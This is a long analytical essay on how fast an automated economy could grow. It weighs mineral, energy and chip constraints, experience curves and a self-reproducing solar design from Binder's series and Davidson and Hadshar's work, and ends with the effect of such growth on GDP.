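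Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, predicted a much sharper rise in costs once the ores run out. In copper ore, the copper forms separate mineral grains, so mills can crush the rock and float the grains out. In ordinary rock, scattered copper atoms replace other atoms in common minerals such as mica. Crushing can't free them, so producers would have to break down the mineral chemically. Skinner called this the mineralogical barrier and gave the energy needed on each side of it as an amount of coal.

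| Source of copper | Copper content | Coal needed per kilogram of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ore in the 1970s | 0.7% | 4 kg |
| Poorest ore | 0.1% | 19 kg |
| Common rock | 0.1% | 188 kg |
| Common rock | 0.01% | 1,866 kg |

Extracting copper from common rock takes about ten times as much energy as extracting it from ore with the same copper content. But large bodies of common rock contain less than 0.1% copper, so moving from the poorest ore to rock with 0.01% would raise energy use almost a hundredfold. These figures are rough because Skinner extrapolated them from research on making aluminium from clay and assumed that every step would work as well as possible.

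Iron, aluminium, magnesium and titanium have no such barrier, because they are abundant enough to form their own minerals in many common rocks. This matters because Binder's fast-growing economy would consist largely of steel machinery and buildings. The richest iron ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest, so Binder estimates that a tenfold expansion would raise mining capital per tonne by at most 40%.

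### How far copper would stretch

Copper is probably the most important of the scarce metals. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Doubling the capital stock would then take another 800 million tonnes. In the table, the amounts to mine are calculated from this assumption, and the other figures are Binder's. The capital needed per tonne rises as the ore grade falls from today's 0.5%.

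| Size of economy | Copper still to mine | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 800 million tonnes | 0.37% | 1.35 times today's |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The US Geological Survey's *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts reserves, the copper that companies could mine profitably now, at 980 million tonnes, barely enough for the first doubling. As of 2015, known deposits held a total of 1.5 billion tonnes, and the survey estimated that undiscovered deposits held another 3.5 billion. An economy five times as large would therefore need more copper from undiscovered deposits than from known ones.

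A tenfold economy would need more copper than the survey estimates exists in both kinds of deposit combined. Allowing for what miners have extracted since 2015, the total would run out when the economy was about seven times its present size. Binder warns that the calculation probably breaks down near ten times the present size, but on these figures it would do so sooner.

This assumes that the larger economy would use copper as today's does. In the United States, 42% of copper goes into buildings and only 7% into industrial machinery, so an economy that built factories instead of homes might need less copper. But an electrified economy would need more cables and motors.

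Aluminium could replace much of the copper. It conducts electricity 61% as well but is much lighter, so an aluminium cable carrying the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use it, and Flanagan also lists it as a substitute in electrical equipment, radiators and refrigeration tubes. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 30% larger. Since aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, the main constraint is the electricity for smelting, about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne.

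Rising mining costs would hardly slow growth, even without substitution, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year over the first few doublings. At emergency utilisation, that would add about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months.

The supply of some minor metals is harder to judge. Gallium is mainly a by-product of zinc and aluminium production, and tellurium of copper and lead production, so their supply responds only weakly to price, according to the IEA. If all industries grew at the same rate, the supply of these by-products would grow with that of the main metals. But there would be a shortage if robots and chips needed more of them, relative to the main metals, than today's products do.

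### How quickly mines could expand

Binder's first doubling takes four to five years. If it required 800 million tonnes of copper over four years, mines would have to produce 200 million tonnes a year, nearly nine times the 23 million they produced in 2025. The 800 million figure is probably too high, since Binder's planner would not duplicate every house. But even half as much copper would require more than four times the 2025 output.

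If aluminium made up the whole copper shortfall in the harder case, smelters would have to produce about 90 million extra tonnes a year, more than doubling their present output. Making the extra aluminium would use about 4% of the electricity the world now generates. Aluminium can't replace copper everywhere, but expanding smelting this much looks much easier than increasing copper mining ninefold.

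New mines would open too late to help with the first doubling. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) calculated for the data company S&P Global that mines take an average of 16 years to go from discovery to production. The 203 operating mines in the sample took an average of 14 years. The other 29, which have not yet opened, are expected to take nearly 30 years, largely because of permits.

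Manalo describes a lead time of 30 years as five times that of the 1990s, but this comparison is misleading because the sample covers only deposits discovered since 1990. A mine in the sample that opened by 1999 can't have taken more than about nine years. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reported that lead times nearly tripled between the 1990s and 2020–24. If that sample had a similar starting date, part of the increase comes from how the sample was chosen.

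Most of the time it takes to open a mine passes before construction. Copper mines in an earlier sample took about 14 years, and Manalo (2023) found that exploration and studies accounted for 12.4 of them. That leaves less than two years for the decision to build and construction. AI could speed up the studies, and robots could drill many more test holes at once. Permits would be harder to speed up. Ecuador revoked the licence for the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it, following protests by farmers and Indigenous groups.

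The first doubling doesn't have to depend on new discoveries. Copper reserves equal about 43 years of current production, so companies could extract known ore much faster if they had enough machinery and permission to use it. According to the IEA, copper smelters outside China also had spare capacity in 2025, running at less than 70% because they couldn't get enough concentrate.

Shortages of other inputs could also limit production. *Acid test* (2026), an article on the trade site Mining.com, describes how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies of sulphur, which chemical plants turn into sulphuric acid. More than 15% of the world's newly mined copper is dissolved out of ore with this acid. Some producers had only 30 to 60 days' stock left. Binder includes such chemicals in the input-output tables but assumes that every supplier expands on time.

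Present plans for copper assume much slower growth than a rapid doubling of production. The IEA expects copper demand to rise by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, or roughly 1.5% a year, and still projects that mines will fall 25% short of what the world needs in 2035. Demand for a mineral can grow faster. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that lithium demand grew around 25% a year over the past two years, a rate that would double it in about three years. But lithium is a small market, so it could draw equipment and workers from the rest of the economy.

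### Why oil would run out and coal would not

People have extracted nearly 1.6 trillion barrels of oil, and Binder estimates that about 1.5 trillion remain recoverable. Binder attributes roughly a third of past consumption, 500 billion barrels, to building the capital that exists today. A fourfold economy would need three more sets of that capital, which would take another 1.5 trillion barrels to build. That would use up all the remaining recoverable oil, even without counting the fuel burned in cars, aircraft and boilers in the meantime.

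The calculation assumes that builders keep using oil as they have in the past. A commenter on Part 1 pointed out that companies already make liquid fuels from coal and gas, and that smelting and power generation rely more on other fossil fuels than on oil. Binder agreed that there are plenty of substitutes. Oil therefore limits how far today's methods can expand, but growth could continue with other fuels.

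Natural gas would last longer, perhaps until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer still, since recoverable resources exceed 10 trillion tonnes and people have used about 400 billion.

Burning that much coal would do enormous damage to the climate. Fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and would release about 150 billion in an economy four times as large with the same energy mix. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so this economy would add about 0.45°C of warming roughly every seven years. Emissions would be higher if coal replaced oil and gas, and each further doubling of the economy would halve the time it takes to add that warming.

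This is a reason to avoid coal, but it would not physically prevent anyone from burning it. Binder's Part 4 gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year with today's energy sources and 0.48 with solar power. At those rates, a country that kept burning fossil fuels would be nearly twice the size of an initially equal, solar-powered rival after one year. Governments that feared each other might well choose coal and gas for the first few doublings, even if they intended to switch later.

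### Growth on solar power

A power source's energy payback time is the time it needs to produce as much energy as went into building it. Binder puts this at about a year for today's large solar farms with silicon panels. Estimates from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems are also on the order of a year, depending on the technology and how sunny the site is.

If a solar farm takes exactly one year to generate the energy used to build it, and all the electricity goes into building more solar farms, solar power can grow at a continuous rate of at most 100% a year. At that rate, it doubles in just over eight months. If half the electricity goes to other uses, doubling takes nearly 17 months at the fastest.

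Published payback times can be too favourable for this purpose. Many count all the fuel a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity as energy saved by the panel, and that fuel contains more energy than the panel delivers. An all-electric economy would have no such fuel to save.

An energy calculation alone leaves out the factories, steel and cables that solar farms also need. In Part 4, Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity throughout the American input-output tables and assumes that large solar farms generate all of it. The calculation keeps emergency utilisation and removes offices and other capital that only human workers need, so growth with today's energy sources is faster than in Part 1.

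| | Today's energy sources | All-electric economy on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the power industry to produce enough to replace its own capital | 1 month | 19 months |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

A power industry that runs on solar takes much longer to replace itself than one that runs on gas, because nearly all of solar's cost comes at the start. A gas-fired station needs relatively little equipment for the electricity it generates, and its owner buys fuel only as the station uses it. A solar farm's owner in effect pays for 25 years of electricity in advance, which is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year or two.

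Switching to solar power lowers Binder's growth rate by 58%, whereas Part 1's allowance for costlier mining and energy lowered it by only 11%. If solar power also reduced Part 1's rate at emergency utilisation by 58%, that rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.33, and the economy would double in about two years. The estimated doubling times of 14 months or less therefore seem to depend on continued fossil fuel use or better solar technology.

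Even 0.48 may be too high for present technology. For this calculation, Binder describes the power industry as solar panels and doesn't mention batteries, which Part 1 found would slow growth substantially if included. The commenter who mentioned fuels made from coal and gas also objected that the four hours of storage in Part 1 would not be enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. The 0.48 figure doesn't seem to include construction lags either. An average lag of half a year would reduce it to 0.39 and lengthen the doubling time to 21 months.

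Cheaper panels would narrow the gap, and so would panels designed to last only a year. But even free energy would raise Binder's fastest rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### Sunlight and waste heat

Land would eventually limit solar power. At a sunny site, Binder's panel delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. If all land were that sunny, covering it would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times the 18 terawatts people use now. That would allow 8.4 doublings, or about 12 years of growth at 0.48 a year. Covering 5% of the land would allow four doublings, or six years. Floating panels at sea could add more, at a higher cost.

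Almost all of the 18 terawatts people use ends up as heat. This comes to about 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible next to the roughly 4 watts that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. If nuclear power supplied about 2,000 terawatts, waste heat alone would match that effect. Energy use would reach this level after nearly seven doublings.

Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight. The amount depends on the surface they cover. Suppose desert sand absorbs 65% of sunlight and a panel 90%, at a site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre. The panel then adds 50 watts of heat per square metre, slightly more than the electricity it delivers. On dark ground or open water it would add little or none.

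Herrmann-Pillath argues in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* that heat and other thermodynamic constraints rule out explosive growth, but gives no figures. The calculations here suggest that production could double several times before waste heat becomes a serious problem. At one doubling every year or two, production would still reach that point within about a decade.

### Can chip production double every year?

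A commenter on Part 1 suggested that advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Chip-making is extremely complex and has long lead times, so even a huge increase in spending might not expand it fast enough. The commenter thought chips might become the limit only after four doublings, and did not expect them to prevent fairly fast growth overall.

Binder replied that chip plants make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that if they take longer to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. Binder had not studied chips in detail, however, and acknowledged that a shortage could be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries.

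Binder's argument holds for an economy that is already growing steadily. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its first plant in Japan took from April 2022 to December 2024. If plants take three years to build and capacity doubles annually, companies must have seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Materials are tied up for an average of a year and a half before a plant starts production, which makes each plant about 2.8 times as expensive. Since computing is a small part of total costs in Binder's model, the economy could still afford the plants.

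Getting to that point is difficult because nobody starts with seven times today's chip capacity under construction, and a plant started now can't produce chips for two or three years. New plants also need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the type that prints the finest patterns.

ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together these increases would raise output by 69% in two years, while annual doubling would quadruple it. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. The number of ASML machines in service could grow faster than that for a while, but not indefinitely.

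In October 2026, ASML said that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). It sold 113 new machines of all types in the third quarter, and Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that customers were discussing orders for 2029 and 2030.

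ASML's plans are good evidence about the next two years but weaker evidence about the fastest possible growth, because ASML relies on human engineers and would lose money if it expanded for a boom that ended early. AI that could design machines and train robots to assemble them might expand production much faster.

The first robots would not need many chips. By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips can control about 30 robots, so 10 million robots would need about 2.7 million chips. Nvidia alone sold several million comparable chips in 2025. A billion robots would need about 270 million chips, and AI doing office work would compete for the same supply. If controlling a robot takes ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, even 10 million robots would need 27 million chips.

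A third commenter argued that production of older types of chips should be easier to expand, because manufacturers can make them without ASML's most advanced machines. AI could run on these chips too, but it would need more of them and more electricity, which is also slow to expand. Better software could help more than older chips, since the computing needed for a given task has been falling quickly.

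Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the early doublings than to set a permanent limit. Binder's reply does not show how long the delay would last, because it concerns an economy that already has enough chip plants.

### How far the historical record helps

People have predicted mineral shortages many times, yet growth has continued. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals, including copper, would not rise over the next ten years, and Simon won. Average copper ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, yet mines now produce far more copper. Skinner knew this argument from history and answered that technology "has never had to face a real, global shortage of any material".

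Nearly half a century later, no such shortage has occurred, which supports the optimists' view. But their evidence comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year. Copper grades took about 125 years to halve twice. In Binder's scenario, an economy growing at 0.48 a year would be five times as large in just over three years, and the poorest ore in use would by then have half of today's average grade.

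A mine opens an average of 16 years after its deposit is discovered. An economy growing 3% a year takes 23 years to double, so a company can find a deposit and open a mine before demand has doubled once. If the economy doubled every 17 months, the average mine would open after the eleventh doubling. High prices would still encourage people to look for new deposits and invent substitutes, but the results might come too late.

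Synthetic rubber is probably the best precedent for a fast response to a shortage. Japan cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber in 1942, and Americans built a replacement industry in four years. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, just as engineers now know how to wind motors with aluminium. Where a substitute exists, a shortage would probably slow growth for a few years without ending it. At Binder's solar-powered rate, though, production would otherwise double almost three times in four years.

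## Whether later doublings would be faster

An economy that grows at a steady 0.69 a year doubles every year. In the baseline, Binder assumes that factories keep using the methods of 2017, so the growth rates stay constant. Binder considers this assumption conservative and expects it to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds vastly outnumber human ones and have developed new technology.

One round of improvements would raise the growth rate to a new constant level. If the doubling time fell from a year to six months after three years, the economy would double 17 times in ten years instead of ten times, and end up 128 times larger than without the improvements. If methods kept improving, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Davidson and Hadshar argue for continuing improvement, while Binder calculates the effect of a single round in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

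### How experience lowers costs

Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, the same robots can build twice as many new ones in a year, so their growth rate doubles. To estimate how soon that would happen, they use experience curves. The investment firm ARK Invest reports that robot costs halve with each doubling of production, but it doesn't provide the raw data. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected curves for other industries. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

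| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. A middle value of three looks reasonable for the price of a single product. It implies that costs fall by 21% per doubling, close to the 20% that Todd assumed for humanoids. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launches, found that the cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the total payload ever launched, or 21% for each doubling. But the upper limit of five seems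 too low, because the ranges for chemicals, energy and agriculture all extend to ten.

The figures for the first four sectors come from 62 technologies that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They tested how well several rules would have predicted past costs. The best was Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did almost as well. The two were hard to tell apart because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a forecast based on the number of doublings matches one based on the number of years.

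Forecasts for an industrial explosion depend heavily on whether past cost savings came from production or from research. Suppose that production of a machine has doubled every ten years and its cost has halved every 30. If the savings came from production, an industry that doubled every year would halve its costs in three years. If they came from research that happened to take place over the same period, halving the cost might still take 30 years. AI could do far more research in a year than people do, which makes the faster forecast more plausible. But some experiments, such as running a gearbox until it wears out, take time however many researchers there are.

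### Why the formula must break down

Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

| Doublings completed | Years elapsed | Output compared with the start | Time for the next doubling |
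|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 times | 6 months |
| 6 | 4.5 | 64 times | 3 months |
| 9 | 5.25 | 512 times | 6.5 weeks |
| 12 | 5.63 | 4,096 times | 23 days |
| 30 | 5.99 | 1.1 billion times | 9 hours |

The total time never quite reaches six years, however many doublings we add, so the formula predicts infinite output at six years. If the doubling time halved after every doubling, the formula would predict this at two years, and if it halved after every five doublings, at ten years. Infinite output is impossible, so the formula must fail before the predicted time.

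Davidson and Hadshar's own extrapolation has the same problem. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as much energy as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids have ever been made, so reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, the last takes a few days on their slowest experience curve, a few hours on the middle one, and about 0.03 seconds on the fastest, which is too short for a signal travelling at the speed of light to cross the Earth's diameter.

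They use this to argue that robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks before running out of energy, not as a forecast. Even this argument depends on starting with very few robots. Power stations, mines and steelworks already exist on a huge scale, so they have far fewer doublings left to improve in. Using 5% of the sunlight would multiply today's 18 terawatts by about 560, which is only nine doublings. The middle experience curve would then reduce a one-year doubling time to about six weeks, and the slowest to about three and a half months.

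Construction lags would slow the acceleration further. If new capital took three months to come into use, even the middle curve's thousandfold improvement would cut the doubling time only to about 16 days, instead of nine hours. To double production faster than that, builders would have to shorten the lag too. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

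### Methods for an economy without workers

In Part 3, Binder examines how much faster industry could grow with methods that already exist or that companies have used before. Today's methods save labour because people are expensive. In an automated economy labour would be cheap, so companies would try to save machines and buildings instead. With 2017 methods, emergency utilisation and the fastest realistic construction, Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which would double the economy in about 12 months.

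Removing everything that exists only for human staff raises the rate to 0.88 and shortens the doubling time to nine and a half months. The largest savings come from offices, including rent, followed by management and administrative services. Binder also takes 10% off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings, because they would no longer need driver's cabs, toilets or car parks. Some of these cuts are guesses, particularly those for lawyers and accountants, who deal partly with employment and partly with matters that a company run by AI would still face. Even so, Binder is most confident about this improvement, because a factory without people clearly needs no offices.

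Better management adds much less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, the part that researchers attribute to management, research, computing and workers' education. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and errors in the data. Closing a third of the gap would raise productivity by roughly 12 to 17%, but Binder assumes that half of this gain would only save labour, which would already be cheap.

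This is far below the two-to-fourfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar allow for AI management, and it has better support because it leaves out advantages that a manager couldn't copy. They estimate a doubling time of about two years from the value of American factories and their output. A 15% gain would shorten that only to 21 months.

### Equipment that doesn't last

Cheap equipment that wears out quickly becomes attractive when the economy grows fast. Suppose a $100 machine lasts 30 years and a $75 machine that does the same work lasts five. The yearly cost of using either is roughly

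price × (interest rate + share that wears out each year)

At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $8 a year and the cheap one about $19. In an economy that doubles every year, investors could earn 69% elsewhere, so the durable machine would cost $73 a year and the cheap one $67. The durable machine's 30-year life would add little to its value because the economy would grow a billionfold in that time.

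Companies can save only so much in this way, because a foundation must still carry the weight of the building and a cable must still carry the current. Binder asked the AI model Claude to estimate how much designers could save on each kind of equipment. On those estimates, the growth rate would rise by up to 0.17 a year, with about half the gain coming from cheaper buildings and other structures. No measurements support the estimates, and Binder considers them somewhat aggressive, though assuming a uniform 10% saving is probably too cautious.

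Companies could also replace specialised machinery with more labour. On Binder's figures, robots and computing can do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage, so many robots with simple tools might be cheaper than one elaborate machine. How far companies would go depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly they respond to a change in relative prices. At zero, they can't change their methods. At 0.5, making labour 12 times cheaper relative to machinery would multiply the labour used per machine by the square root of 12, or about 3.5.

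In Binder's calculation, half of all industries more than halve their ordinary equipment per unit of output and more than double their use of robots and computing. Binder advises against taking these results too seriously, because the elasticities come from small changes in wages. Robots could plausibly replace conveyors and packing machines, but a smelter can't produce the same amount of metal with half its furnaces just because it has more robots to tend them.

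### Recipes from 1947

Past economies provide better evidence that industry can run with less machinery. Binder calculated the maximum growth rate of the American economy at several dates since 1947, assuming free labour, and found that it had more than halved. Companies had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also required more capital for each unit of output. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill that employs 50 people, compared with five at a modern mill. If robots do the work, the older mill is the better investment because it has less machinery per tonne of steel.

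To combine the best methods of different periods, Binder imagines five islands with the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity, but each must provide its own construction and business services. An aluminium smelter from 1972 therefore needs 1972 builders and lawyers. A computer program chooses the cheapest source of each good.

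Of the 398 industries, 97 make goods that Binder could compare across at least some of the five years. The comparison is most reliable for goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For others, Binder had to use prices adjusted for inflation, which can hide changes in quality. For most heavy industrial goods, the program uses methods from the oldest economies, and for most machinery it uses methods from 1987. Unlike the redesigned equipment, these methods have worked on a large scale. However, part of the saving presumably comes from doing without pollution controls.

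The table shows Binder's results at emergency utilisation with fast construction.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without provision for staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Old recipes for the most comparable goods, without provision for staff | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
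| Old recipes for all comparable goods, without provision for staff, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower half of that range has better support, because the most reliable historical comparisons give a rate of 1.12 once offices and similar costs are removed, and none of these results reaches 2.

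The whole range also assumes that owners reinvest everything and that power comes from today's energy sources. Switching to solar power lowered Binder's growth rate by 58% in a similar calculation. The same reduction would lower a range of 1–2 to about 0.4–0.8, which means production would double every 10 to 20 months.

The historical results also weaken Davidson and Hadshar's case for continuing acceleration. American output grew roughly ninefold between 1947 and 2017, a little over three doublings. On their middle curve, that much experience should have doubled the rate at which industry could reproduce itself. Instead the rate fell by more than half. Experience made goods cheaper, but much of the saving was in labour, and labour savings would no longer matter in an automated economy. Companies that needed to save capital would probably have learned different things, so the decline need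 not continue. But a curve for falling prices doesn't show how quickly companies would learn to save capital.

### A solar power system built to last a year

New technology could speed up doubling more than older methods could, and Binder's series examines this in most detail for energy. Part 4 describes a solar power system designed to reproduce itself as quickly as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. The films contain two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. Batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into iron, which turns back into rust as they discharge. Aluminium lines carry the power to the factories.

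Binder designed every part to last only one year. Much of the material in today's solar farms is there to help them survive decades outdoors, and their energy payback time is about a year. Binder's system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, has an energy payback time of about ten days, which would fall to about four without the long power lines.

If all the power went into building more of the system, a ten-day payback time would let it double in about a week. But materials also take time to pass through each stage of production, and the factories that make the panels and cables take energy to build.

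| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the power system | 35 | 7 days |
| The same, with production delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Energy for the system and the factories that make it | 20 | 13 days |
| The same, with production and construction delays | 16 | 16 days |

The energy used to build factories would matter more if production doubled quickly. For example, building an aluminium smelting cell takes about as much energy as the cell uses to make metal in 16 days. Spread over a normal working life, that energy would be negligible. But in a system that doubled every 16 days, the average cell would be only 23 days old, so each tonne of aluminium would in effect take about 70% more energy. Slow deliveries would also lengthen the doubling time. Allowing up to 12 days for transport and waiting at each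 step gives doubling times of between about ten days and a month across four versions of the design.

Nobody has built this system. Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, and Binder assumes about 25% for cheap film that lasts a year outdoors. Engineers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder also used Claude to work out how light each factory could be. Some of these designs are much lighter than existing plants. By the same measure, today's aluminium plants take 38 days, compared with 16 for the lighter design, and today's copper plants take 72 days, compared with 21.

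The first shortages would be of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite layers need. Known reserves would run out at 60 to 70 terawatts, less than two doublings from today's energy use. Producers could extract iodine from seawater, and Binder thinks other designs could avoid caesium.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for more exploratory engineering of this kind and names Binder's design as the only public example that makes its assumptions about AI explicit. The method uses known physics to show that a technology is possible, without predicting when anyone will build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples.

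Shulman told 80,000 Hours that energy production might eventually double in about a month. He started from the best thin-film panels in deserts, which take about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and expected roughly another tenfold improvement. His evidence was that the price of solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to around $1. This price drop is weaker support than Binder's design, because prices can fall through cheaper labour as well as lower energy use.

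Even if the solar design works, it sets a limit only on how fast energy production could grow. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might take longer to double.

### What living things show

People who expect very short doubling times often cite several organisms that reproduce much faster than any industrial system. The table compares these organisms with two proposals for fast-copying machines.

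| System | Doubling time | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | a couple of hours | Yes |
| Fruit flies | about a day | Yes, with food supplied |
| Duckweed | a couple of days | Yes |
| Binder's solar power system | 16 days | No, and some parts have worked only in laboratories |
| Machine shop at a fifth of normal size | 5 weeks | No |
| Rats | 6 weeks | Yes, with food supplied |

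The figure for flies assumes that the female lays 100 eggs a day and every egg survives. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that two flies could then become 202 in eight days. They think bacteria are probably too simple to build a modern economy and flies may be too weak, so they treat rats as the more cautious comparison. From these examples, they take days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double.

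They prefer animals mainly because animals have brains. But AI would already provide the control, and no organism can make steel, motors or chips. Flies and rats also depend on other organisms for food, like the farm chickens in Shulman's comparison. Cyanobacteria come closest to full closure, since they need little more than sunlight, air, water and minerals, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Epoch AI accepts that these comparisons prove physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about machines. A comparison with elephants would be just as justified and would give a slower forecast.

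A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar proposed getting around the small size of flies by breeding a large mass of small creatures and merging them into big biological robots, much as a caterpillar's body is rebuilt into a butterfly. However, a caterpillar only rearranges its own tissue, and nobody knows how to combine thousands of animals into one working body. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post, argues that hybrids of organisms and ordinary machines could come close to the speeds that people expect from nanotechnology, though no such hybrid exists.

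### Smaller machines and nanotechnology

The engineer who commented on Binder's Part 3 expected the largest gain to come from making everything smaller. A machine tool at a fifth of normal size has 1/125 of the mass. If its cutter moves at the same speed but makes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, it removes 1/25 as much metal per minute, so it can process its own weight in metal five times as fast. The engineer estimated that a machine shop at this scale could copy itself in five weeks, which implies about 25 weeks at full size. The small machines could multiply first and build larger ones later.

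The principle is sound for cutting and assembly, but the engineer acknowledged that ovens and electric motors don't follow it. Small furnaces also lose heat faster for their size, and small parts need finer tolerances to fit equally well. Replacing each machine with 125 small ones could also require many more chips to control them. The five-week estimate is very rough, since the engineer gave the same result for a fivefold reduction in size in one comment and a fourfold reduction in another.

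Nanotechnology, the last of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, would take miniaturisation to its limit, with machines that build things on an atomic scale. They expect such machines to work faster because small objects have more surface for their volume and can take in material more quickly. They cite Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) for the engineering argument. The molecular machines in living cells can copy themselves, but they make a limited range of biological materials. Nobody has built a molecular machine that can make whatever its designer wants.

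Binder's solar calculation suggests that even with nanotechnology, energy production would probably take weeks to double, because solar power would still need batteries for the night and long cables to carry it across a country. But Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days if tiny machines could do all their work beside the panels that powered them.

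## Human tasks, adoption and the effect on GDP

Robots could make almost all of the world's factory goods and still account for a small share of GDP, because GDP counts each good at its price and goods would become much cheaper as machines multiplied. "Robots taking over production" may mean that robots make most goods, do most of the work or generate most of national income, and these shares could differ enormously.

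### Why GDP could rise much less than physical output

Suppose that people spend 80% of their money on goods that robots can make and 20% on services that only people can provide. The value of extra goods then depends on the elasticity of substitution between goods and services. At an elasticity of 0.5 they complement each other, so each extra batch of goods adds less unless services grow as well. Total output is

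output = 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ goods + 0.2 ÷ services)

with goods and services measured as multiples of their starting levels. If goods rise a thousandfold and services stay the same, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.2), or just under 5. No quantity of goods could raise it above 5.

Official GDP figures would show roughly the same thing, because statisticians in the United States and many other countries update the prices they use every year. In this example, the price of goods relative to services falls to a millionth of its starting level. Valued at the starting prices, output would be 800 times as large.

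If goods doubled every year, measured output would grow by 67% in the first year and by 0.4% in the tenth. GDP figures would show a short boom that faded, even though factories kept doubling.

The fivefold limit assumes that nobody moves from making goods to providing services. If a fifth of workers provided services at the start and everyone else joined them, the supply of services would rise fivefold.

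| After a thousandfold rise in goods | Services unchanged | Five times as many services |
|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 5 times the start | 25 times the start |
| Output at starting prices | 800 times | 801 times |
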